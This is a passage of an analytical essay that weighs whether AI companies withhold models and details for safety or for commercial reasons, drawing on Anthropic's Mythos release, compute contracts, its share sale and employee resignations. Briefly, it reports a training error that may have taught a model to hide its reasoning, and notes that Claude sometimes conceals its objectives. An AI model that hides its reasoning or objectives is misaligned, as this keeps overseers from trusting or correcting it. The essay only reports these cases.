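Considering each withheld detail separately helps a little in judging whether safety or competition motivated the secrecy. Either could explain hiding the training method, since publishing it would help both competitors and careless developers. OpenAI described the sources of its training data only as publicly available data and data licensed from others. Fear of competitors or lawsuits explains that omission more easily than safety does.

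OpenAI was much more open about how well GPT-4 performed. It published scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which the model placed around the top 10% of test takers. It also reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. That result could impress investors, but it also showed rivals that larger training runs gave predictable returns. A company desperate to be first might have kept the result secret, although earlier research had already shown similar patterns.

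In the report, OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who would advise on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Stating this plan was easy, but carrying it out would be some evidence that safety mattered, particularly if the advisers were free to criticise OpenAI.

Developers now publish much more about how their models behave, but not about how they make them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a 244-page *system card*, a document describing a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests, along with a separate 59-page update on risk. When it released the successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June, it did not disclose their size, architecture, training data or training methods, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. Commercial secrecy is enough to explain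 these omissions but not the hundreds of pages about danger, though those pages may also reassure regulators and impress customers.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several plausible reasons for holding Model 2 back: the company may have specialised it for internal work, may consider it too dangerous to release, or may fear that it would speed up others. That fear could be about safety or about losing a lead.

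Secrecy also depends on a company's market position. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Its developer, Moonshot, had less of a lead to protect and could win users by giving the weights away. If Moonshot took the lead, it might stop publishing its weights even if its beliefs about what AI could do had not changed.

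### Tests for separating trade protection from fear

An analyst can distinguish an ordinary trade secret from a strategic one by examining how the company protects it and what the company gives up to do so.

| What to check | If the company is protecting a trade secret | If it fears misuse or a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the protection can stop | Competitors and ordinary thieves | Also a state's intelligence service |
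| Effect on the company's own staff | Small, because delay costs sales | Staff accept slower work and narrower access |
| What happens once competitors catch up | The protection lapses | It may continue |
| What the company guards most tightly | Whatever earns the most | Whatever could do the most harm, even if few customers want it |

Published security standards help show whom a company is trying to stop. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of protection for model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to LLM Stats, a model comparison site, Anthropic held Mythos Preview under its own ASL-3 standard. The 2025 version of that standard covered criminals and corporate spies but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. That falls short of RAND's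 top two levels and is close to what a company with a valuable trade secret would want.

This is some evidence, though not very strong, against a strong superweapon belief at Anthropic in 2025, since RAND thought that reaching the highest security level would probably require government help. Anthropic later told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed a training run to strengthen its protection against theft. The new measures would be better evidence of strategic fear if they can stop a state and not just a competitor.

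Refusing customers can also reveal whom a company wants to stop. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned away firms under Chinese control. Refusing a Chinese-controlled bank or retailer that has no plan to build a model gives up revenue for much less commercial benefit than refusing a rival AI laboratory does. Such a refusal fits Amodei's stated primary concern, that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. It could also be meant to stop these customers from reselling access to distillers, or to please Washington.

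Anthropic's employees could use Mythos from 24 February, more than three months before the public got a version. In a forum thread started by joanv, readers of the system card worked out that the company had apparently spent about a day checking the model's alignment, meaning whether it would act as its developers intended, before letting employees use it. A company that was mainly afraid of the model escaping control would probably have waited longer before giving its own staff access. Anthropic's conduct suggests that it was more worried about what outsiders would do with the model.

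If a company keeps protecting something after competitors catch up, that is stronger evidence against a commercial motive than ending the protection would be for one. GPT-4's training method can't be worth much to a competitor by now, so if OpenAI continues to withhold it, the original commercial reason has largely gone, though the risk of copyright lawsuits remains. Ending protection is even harder to interpret. In October 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Once criminals can get the same ability elsewhere, even a company that sincerely feared misuse would gain little by withholding its own model.

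Comparing how tightly a company guards different abilities is often the most useful test. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June but blocked it from answering questions in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered these questions instead. Anthropic kept selling Fable 5 for coding and office work, which is presumably worth far more to it. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against it. If so, Anthropic is losing some customers to guard an ability that earns it little.

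Anthropic's protection against distillation is weak evidence of fear, because it brings a large commercial benefit and seems to harm few legitimate users. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which the company published in October, reports that new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic had restricted access to Claude's reasoning and called the system "roughly as robust" as the safeguards against bioweapons. Anthropic also said that the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of cases. If that figure refers to legitimate users, fewer than one in 1,000 would be affected.

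Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, complained that Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to questions about designing chips for machine learning. This restriction is especially hard to classify because Anthropic might have feared that AI would speed up AI development too much, or it might have wanted to slow down other developers. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested, so whatever its motive, it was not willing to face much anger to keep the policy.

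### What withholding Mythos cost

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to participants in *Project Glasswing*, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Anthropic's eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5, the version without the same restrictions, for vetted partners.

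Anthropic therefore withheld the model for 105 days counting from the first internal use, or 63 days counting from the announcement. Amodei's figure of four months depends on the earlier starting point. According to the Russian report, he said that Anthropic had planned to release the model in February, but in Constantin's account he said only that the company first had Mythos-class models then. The difference matters because even a harmless product takes time to test and prepare. If that would have taken five weeks, safety concerns account for at most 70 of the 105 days.

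Two days after the announcement, Wiblin (2026) argued in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* that Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was "quite a costly one". Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion three months later, which he took as a sign of how useful its previous model was. Mythos had advanced more than twice as far as the trend predicted. Wiblin concluded that selling it would probably push annualised revenue "into the hundreds of billions".

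If revenue had jumped to $200 billion a year on the day of the announcement, the 63-day wait would have cost Anthropic about $29 billion in sales. If the release had added another $21 billion a year, matching the previous quarter's gain, the loss would have been about $3.6 billion. The lower figure is more plausible because customers take time to switch, and Mowshowitz later described the adoption of Fable 5 as relatively low.

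Lost sales also overstate the net cost, because Anthropic would have paid to run the model for those customers, and some of them bought later. Suppose it lost $3.6 billion in sales and would have kept half of that after expenses. If $800 million of the remaining $1.8 billion arrived later anyway, the loss falls to $1 billion, before subtracting any benefit from publicity. The $100 million in credits adds little, since it was just over a day's revenue at $30 billion a year and was going to organisations that could become large customers.

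Amodei instead measures what Anthropic gave up by its lead over competitors, writing that it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But its staff kept using the model throughout, so the company lost more of its lead in the market than in research. Amodei was also defending the company's record against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and he chose which nine decisions to list as sacrifices.

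According to LLM Stats, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos did not result from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The decision is therefore better evidence of what the company's leaders thought at the time than routine compliance would have been.

### The case that it was promotion

Sceptics offered a simpler explanation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and announcing a model too dangerous to release could impress investors before the company had a product ready to sell. One critic pointed out that Wiblin gave no source for his revenue estimate and treated the company's advertising as fact.

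The critic also objected to how Wiblin described the model's abilities. Wiblin reported that Mythos could turn a flaw in Firefox into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for the previous model. But Anthropic had run this test on an imitation of Firefox that lacked important defences, and Mythos nearly always used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. Without those bugs, its rate of full success fell to 4.4% in Anthropic's own tests. Other researchers had found many of the same vulnerabilities with much smaller open models. This suggests that the danger was smaller than the headlines implied, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders thought so.

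In reply, another commenter said that companies rarely market a business product by calling it extremely dangerous or by publishing long lists of its faults. The best example is Anthropic's disclosure of a training error that outsiders could hardly have found. In about 8% of Mythos's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, the system that assigned the rewards could see the model's reasoning, so Mythos might have learned to hide what it was thinking. This disclosure is hard to explain as promotion, but it is better evidence that Anthropic takes safety reporting seriously than that it withheld Mythos for safety reasons, since a company can write a candid document and still time its publication to suit investors.

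Tech Trenches, a software blog, lists several Anthropic warnings that came close to a product launch or a financing event, but its author says he cannot prove anyone timed them. Coincidences like this are easy to find. If a company has ten such events a year, and any warning within ten days before or after one counts as close, those periods can cover 210 days, or 58% of the year. More than half of warnings issued at random would then look suspicious. Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares on 1 June, nearly eight weeks after it announced Mythos, a wider gap than in some of the blog's other examples.

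The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that the capability was real, which settled one part of the dispute. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the head of the National Security Agency had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Mowshowitz had argued earlier in *Claude Mythos* that a false claim would quickly backfire, because Anthropic had given the model to the world's largest technology and security companies.

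The tests rule out the accusation that the model Anthropic withheld lacked the capabilities it claimed, but they don't establish why Anthropic withheld it. The results are consistent with both a fear that criminals would use the model and a desire for attention.

CSET observes that developers choose how to reveal a capability as well as whether to reveal it. Anthropic withheld the model but announced what it could do, and the publicity came from the announcement. Warning the affected software makers privately would have been better evidence of a purely protective motive. But a secret shared among more than 50 organisations might not have lasted long, and a public warning also helped companies outside the programme to prepare.

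Anthropic's behavior after the share sale should be more informative. The company's shares began trading on 19 November. Ten days earlier it had released a new version, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it still restricts to vetted security teams and life scientists. If the restrictions last for years after the sale, promoting the shares becomes a less convincing explanation for them.

### Scarce computing capacity

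Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve everyone. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that this suspicion had grown by May, partly because the company's services were unreliable. Anthropic said it had acted purely for safety.

R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* gives evidence that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Three days before announcing Mythos, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their Claude plans with outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, and the head of its coding product, Boris Cherny, said that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". Anthropic's chat service had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, with about 27 hours of interruptions. The problem was not unique to Anthropic, since OpenAI had recently closed its video service Sora to free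 chips for other work.

Prices are consistent with a shortage too. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced, five times the price of the previous model, Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 and $50. It may have charged less because the new models were cheaper to run or because it had obtained more chips.

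A company that is short of chips would normally raise its price until demand fell to what it could serve. Anthropic instead turned away people who would have paid, while giving free credits to organisations that maintain open-source software. A chip shortage also can't easily explain why, in June, Anthropic still sold Mythos 5 only to vetted partners when it sold Fable 5 to anyone at the same price.

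A likelihood ratio can express how strong the June release is as evidence. Suppose that in May an analyst thought danger and scarce chips equally likely to be the main reason for the limits. If the main reason was danger, there might have been an 80% chance that Anthropic would later sell the model but block its answers about hacking. If it was scarce chips, the chance might have been only 5%, because answering a question about hacking takes no more computing power than answering one about tax. The ratio is 16, so the probability of danger rises from 50% to 94%. The release is much weaker evidence against promotion, because there is perhaps a 40% chance that a company trying to create mystique would also have kept a restricted version. The ratio is then 2, so if danger and promotion had seemed equally likely, the probability of danger would rise only to 67%.

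These reasons can also coexist. With too few chips for its existing customers, Anthropic could have served new Mythos users only by serving someone else less. Withholding the model would then have cost it much less than Wiblin thought. The shortage weakens the evidence even if it wasn't the motive, because a company that is only mildly worried will still take a precaution that costs it almost nothing.

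At most, the episode shows that Anthropic's leaders thought one model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Someone with the limited-impact belief could agree, just as a chemical company can refuse to sell a poison to the public without thinking that chemistry will end civilisation. Legal risk alone might have justified a delay if criminals were likely to use the model against hospitals. To support the broader hazard belief, an analyst would need evidence that Anthropic also accepts losses to guard against dangers that have not yet appeared in a test.

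### The earlier delay of Claude

Anthropic had held back a model before. A case study in CSET's 2023 study of costly signals contrasts OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET concluded that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. It classified the lost business as an installment cost.

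Anthropic did not advertise the model it was withholding, so promotion explains this delay less well than it explains the Mythos announcement. Scarce resources explain it better, since the company was young and might have struggled to serve millions of users. Anthropic ended the delay after a competitor's release had removed most of the reason for it. A company that wanted to avoid starting a race would be expected to do this, but so would a cautious company that was waiting for someone else to test the market. Some observers suspect that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude and hurried ChatGPT out in response. If so, the delay did not prevent a race, though Anthropic may still have expected it to.

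Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board. According to New York Times reporting relayed by Futurism, Altman reprimanded her in an email, saying the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. He objected to the damage a director's criticism could do, not to how CSET had interpreted Anthropic's delay. A chief executive under investigation would have had reason to object whatever he believed about AI.

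The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner later said that the conflict had reached a crisis after the paper appeared (Fortune, 2024). She said the four directors who fired him had concluded, after years of such disputes, that they could not believe what he told them. The quarrel is better evidence about Toner's beliefs than about Altman's. She probably meant her published praise of a competitor, because publishing it while on OpenAI's board was likely to cause her trouble.

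## Spending, fundraising and what insiders give up

The critics who thought Anthropic had withheld Mythos for publicity were applying a broader argument, that AI companies call their technology dangerous because doing so helps sell it. If they are right, such warnings are poor evidence that the companies believe the technology is dangerous, and an analyst should look at what companies and their staff do with their money.

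### How alarm can raise money

Investors value a young company partly by the market it might win. If they expect one to earn $50 billion a year from programming tools, and also give it a 5% chance of earning $1 trillion a year by taking over much of the world's office work, that chance adds $50 billion to its expected annual earnings, doubling them. A warning that AI could overpower humanity can suggest the larger market as well as a promise can, because a system that capable could presumably also do office work.

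The prospect of a larger market makes losses look like the cost of entering it. Warnings about powerful AI also help companies hire, since many researchers want to work on something important and some want to make it safe. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that the mathematician Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for caring more about safety. Anthropic's warnings presumably helped create that reputation.

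In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, says that companies have made big investments that "have to pay off", so they claim the technology is too dangerous for anyone else to operate, which makes everyone depend on them. AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads*, a programmer's blog post from September 2026, applies this argument to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to sell shares. The post's evidence is mixed, since Nvidia's shares fell about 2% in the few days after Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, declared that AGI had arrived.

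Anthropic also had less need to excuse its losses than the headlines suggested. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that became more valuable as the company did, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). By its own adjusted measure, the company made an operating profit of $4.1 billion.

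### A strange way to sell software

The usual reply is that telling business customers a product is dangerous is a strange way to sell it. Anthropic would be taking a considerable risk by doing so, because about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

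Warnings about AI in general are easier to explain as advertising to customers than a company's warnings about its own product. A general warning applies equally to competitors' products and may lead a nervous buyer to choose the supplier that seems most careful. Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic chose to focus on businesses because this was "synergistic with our focus on safety". But a warning that Claude itself sometimes conceals its objectives gives the same buyer a reason to choose a competitor.

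Comparing what companies tell different audiences would help decide between the two explanations. If alarm attracts capital, companies should sound most alarmed in front of investors, but Anthropic's prospectus was milder than Amodei's essays. That is some evidence against the advertising argument, though lawyers would have toned down the prospectus anyway. The companies that spend most on AI rarely express alarm. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) found no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's third-quarter results. However, both have large established businesses, and a start-up may need a more exciting story.

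It would also help to know how investors respond to warnings. Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By then Amodei had called for a slowdown and Coxon had resigned with a warning about human extinction. These warnings clearly did not scare investors away, but they may not have attracted them either, because revenue had grown roughly thirteenfold in a year and that could explain the demand. A fair test would use many warnings whose timing the company did not choose, such as leaks and court disclosures, and compare its share price, orders and job applications over the following days with those of similar companies.

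Concern about AI safety may instead have delayed OpenAI's fundraising. In September Altman called a 2026 share sale inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*. The sale might have raised $60 billion or more. But he may not have given his real reason, since investors were also worried about an AI bubble, and safety is a more flattering reason for delay than weak demand for the shares.

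A company might also stop giving warnings once they no longer bring in money. Amodei repeated his warning on 19 November, after Anthropic had fixed the price of its shares, but the company still expected to need more capital and so still had a financial motive to give warnings. Private records would be better evidence. An email telling staff to mention extinction to investors would support the argument that the warnings are advertising. A decision to keep a warning after the sales team reported losing contracts over it would count against that argument.

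If warnings were proven to raise money, they would be weak evidence that executives are afraid. This would not show that the executives are insincere, since a frightened executive can also profit from giving warnings.

### What ordinary demand can pay for

As of late October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $720–740 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026.

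| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

*Figures from Fitzgerald.*

In the first nine months of the year, these companies spent $496.7 billion, almost all of the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, bought back none of their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

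To apply the net-cost test, an analyst has to estimate what ordinary customers will pay for. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If all four companies divide their spending this way and their data centres last 20 years, the assets bought with their combined $730 billion would depreciate by about $92 billion a year. An 8% return for investors would add about $58 billion in the first year, bringing the total to about $150 billion.

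Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* gives $30.7 billion for Google's cloud, up 103%, and $33.2 billion for Microsoft's Azure, up 48%. Together, the three businesses' annualized revenue was about $157 billion higher than a year earlier. If the new equipment brings in the same amount again, and 60% of that remains after electricity, staff and other running costs, it contributes $94 billion a year. This covers the wear but falls $56 billion short of the investors' return.

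Cloud revenue would have to rise by about another 21% to close the gap. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Someone who believed him would build the data centres even if they didn't expect AI to give anyone a decisive advantage.

These estimates are rough. They assume that cloud customers will cover all the spending, although some of Amazon's goes to warehouses and Meta hopes to earn its money back from advertising and its own AI products. They also count payments from AI developers as ordinary demand. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so part of those companies' revenue depends on what Anthropic expects. An analyst who treated the cloud companies' spending and Anthropic's contracts as independent evidence would count some of the same optimism twice.

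### Anthropic's contracts

Press estimates of what Anthropic had agreed to spend on computing have ranged from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the Reuters and MarketWatch estimates counted different kinds of commitment. The company's later figures make these kinds easier to separate.

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
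|---|---|
| All purchase and lease obligations, to 2045 | $900.9 billion |
| Due in the 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Due before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Subject to conditions or termination rights (included in the total) | $213.8 billion |
| Agreements without a fixed price (not in the total) | $150–175 billion |

The first three amounts come from an amendment of 10 November, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The last two come from a version published eight days earlier, when the total was $895.4 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Subtracting the conditional part from the earlier total leaves about $682 billion of firmer obligations.

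The wording of individual contracts also matters. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $121.3 billion, with some exceptions, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It agreed to pay SpaceXAI "up to" $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Either side can cancel Anthropic's $34.9 billion contract with the cloud provider Lambda because a deadline for leasing a site has passed, though neither had done so, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

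An earlier deal shows how far a contract's total value can exceed the amount it commits a company to pay. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found a contract in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $45 billion over three years. But either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed to less than $4 billion at a time. The companies have since amended some of their agreements.

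Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion equals about $68 billion a year. Business Today cites an estimate by the broker Ashika that the company breaks even when it earns $1.20–1.25 for each dollar of committed computing. At the higher figure, current revenue would support about $54 billion of computing a year.

| Period | Computing bill | Share that present revenue would support | Yearly revenue needed |
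|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion | 77% | $88 billion |
| October 2026 to December 2030 | $451.6 billion | 51% | $133 billion |

Next year's bill therefore requires revenue 30% higher than the present rate, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. The bill up to 2030 requires revenue to average about twice the present rate. That would be a very large business, but smaller than Amazon's cloud business, which takes in about $184 billion a year.

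About half the spending up to 2030 depends on growth that has not happened yet. This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect very large demand, but hardly any evidence that they hold the superweapon belief, because a company that expected only to sell a lot of software would sign the same contracts. The spending is also compatible with the limited-impact belief, since a product can sell very well and have little strategic importance.

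About half of the total falls due after 2030. This is only weak evidence against the superweapon belief. A company that expected the race to end in a few years would not need computing power in 2040, but it might still sign a long contract, because landlords and lenders require one before they will build or lend. If it also expected to dominate the world, it would not worry much about the later payments.

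Anthropic's use of its chips may be better evidence of what it believes. Serving customers took at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic says customers wanted more than it could supply. It earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving them. Even at half that rate, moving a tenth of its research computing to customers might have brought in about $2 billion. Anthropic gave up this revenue to build better models. It may have had a commercial reason, since customers soon leave a company with an outdated model. If it gave research the same priority when better models no longer attracted customers, that would be stronger evidence of another motive.

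### When building too little is the bigger mistake

Executives often say they would rather build too much than too little. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could use spare capacity elsewhere. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Amazon's Andy Jassy calls AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and says he would have found it more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years.

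A standard result from the theory of stock-keeping shows what this argument implies. If a missing unit of capacity costs a company *u* in lost profit and an unneeded unit costs it *o*, it should buy enough to meet demand with probability

**u/(u + o)**

If a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, the company should buy enough to meet demand in 80% of the cases it can imagine. It will then usually have too much, even if it has made no mistake and holds no unusual belief about AI. Someone with the superweapon belief would consider a shortage almost infinitely worse than a surplus and buy as much as lenders allowed.

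Amodei has described a more cautious policy. In December 2025 he said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, but too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay its bills. He said the company therefore planned for a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to exceed about nine times out of ten. By the formula, Anthropic was treating a surplus as about nine times as costly as a shortage, the opposite of Pichai's view. The two men could still agree about AI, because Google could survive a large surplus and Anthropic might not.

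If Anthropic still followed this rule in November 2026, its contracts, which require it to earn an average of $133 billion a year, imply that it was about 90% confident of doing so. But it may have relaxed the rule, since it had run short of computing power and then gone on what Muppidi and Huang call a "deal spree" in *Future in motion*.

### Whose money is at risk

Spending is better evidence of what people believe when they risk their own money. Anthropic's share sale and accompanying private placement raised more than $107 billion, nearly all of it from other people. The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares for about $1.9 billion. If they together owned 10% of the company, they sold about 1.4% of their holding, so most of their wealth still depends on Anthropic. A founder who expected the company to collapse would probably have sold more, but many founders with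 no special views about AI also sell a few shares to spread their risk.

The founders gave up very little control. According to thezvi, they vote together through a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. This is only weak evidence that they expect to own the most powerful technology in history, because the founders of Google and Meta also kept control through special shares, long before anyone expected superintelligence from either company.

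Loans to AI companies are evidence that lenders expect steady revenue. Thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5%, which a lender earns whether Anthropic becomes a successful software company or something far more powerful. If safe bonds pay 4% and a default would wipe out the whole loan, a lender should lend only if it thinks the chance of repayment in a given year is at least 96%. A shareholder might accept a 90% chance of collapse for a 10% chance of enormous profits, but a lender would not. The loans therefore count slightly against the idea that only a belief in superintelligence keeps money flowing into AI.

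Such loans are now large. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. But lenders may be relying on a guarantee from a company other than the borrower. Cape Fear Advisors found about $35 billion of debt in a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, so those lenders needed confidence in Broadcom more than in Anthropic.

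### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Employees who resign in protest risk their own money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though he valued his shares at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

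After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, so he seems to have lost nothing. But an analyst needs to consider what he expected to lose when he refused. He could have resigned, signed and kept the money, so he was risking it only for the freedom to speak, which would have been worth little to him if he had nothing to say. He later gained a large audience as a forecaster of AI's dangers, but he could hardly have counted on that in April 2024. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he held the hazard belief or at least thought OpenAI was behaving dangerously.

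Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. On 8 September 2026, after four months at Anthropic, he announced his resignation and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left two months before his first shares would have vested and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. AkitaOnRails calls the sacrifice "next to zero" because Coxon did not yet own any of the shares.

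That counts only what he already owned and leaves out what he would have gained by staying. If Anthropic had granted him shares worth $2 million a year, two more months of work would have brought him $1 million of them. Those shares might also have gained up to 45%, because the company's valuation rose from about $965 billion in May to about $1.4 trillion at the November share price. But an experienced researcher could probably find another well-paid job. He seems likely to have lost several hundred thousand dollars or more, which is substantial but probably a smaller share of his wealth than Kokotajlo risked.

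AkitaOnRails also points out that Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, so hype about AI could still make him richer. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, an unlikely way to raise OpenAI's share price, and Altman ruled out a 2026 share sale within days.

The other dispute is about how Coxon's message spread. According to AkitaOnRails, Sacks called the episode a "psyop". He noted that Coxon's account had few followers at the time, that three advocacy groups had promoted the posts within 15 minutes, and that the Wall Street Journal had published its story shortly before the posts appeared. The publication Pirate Wires later obtained an email, dated the day after the posts, in which a communications agency tried to arrange interviews for Coxon. He had told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties on the campaign.

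The publicity is almost no evidence of what he believed, because he would have wanted it whether he sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone or only wanted attention. The email is more relevant to his reliability. If he was working with the agency when he denied it, an analyst should give less weight to his account of what his former colleagues believe. The email does not show that anyone planned the campaign before he resigned.

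One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger kept his job and his shares, but he was criticising his employer as it prepared to sell shares to the public. His case shows that someone can hold the hazard belief and still stay, perhaps because they think they can make the work safer.

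### The employees' letter and the people who sign

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

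An Anthropic employee therefore gave up almost nothing by signing a letter that the chief executive had also signed. Signing may have gained him some goodwill at work, and even a colleague with no strong views might have signed. Employees of companies that had not endorsed the letter took more risk, though probably not much more where senior scientists had also signed. The letter is weak evidence of what any one signer believed, but better evidence that supporting a slowdown in principle had become respectable inside these companies.

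The letter also doesn't show what most employees think. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 staff in September, so even if every signer had worked there, they would have made up only about a fifth of the company. People who thought the letter silly had no reason to say so publicly.

Those who resign in protest are an even more selected group. If five of a company's 5,000 employees leave with public warnings, it could be that 10% of the staff hold the hazard belief and one in 100 of those leaves, or that half hold it and one in 500 of those leaves. Coxon had already changed companies in search of a safer one, so he was more likely than most of his colleagues to act on his fears.

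AI companies' staff as a whole are also self-selected. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at the University of Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about the power of current methods are probably more likely to choose to work at AI companies. This makes the employees' agreement much weaker evidence that they are right, but it matters little to an analyst who only wants to know what they believe. For that analyst, a confidential survey that most employees answered would be more useful than letters or resignations, even though they would give up nothing by answering it.

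## Companies asking to be regulated

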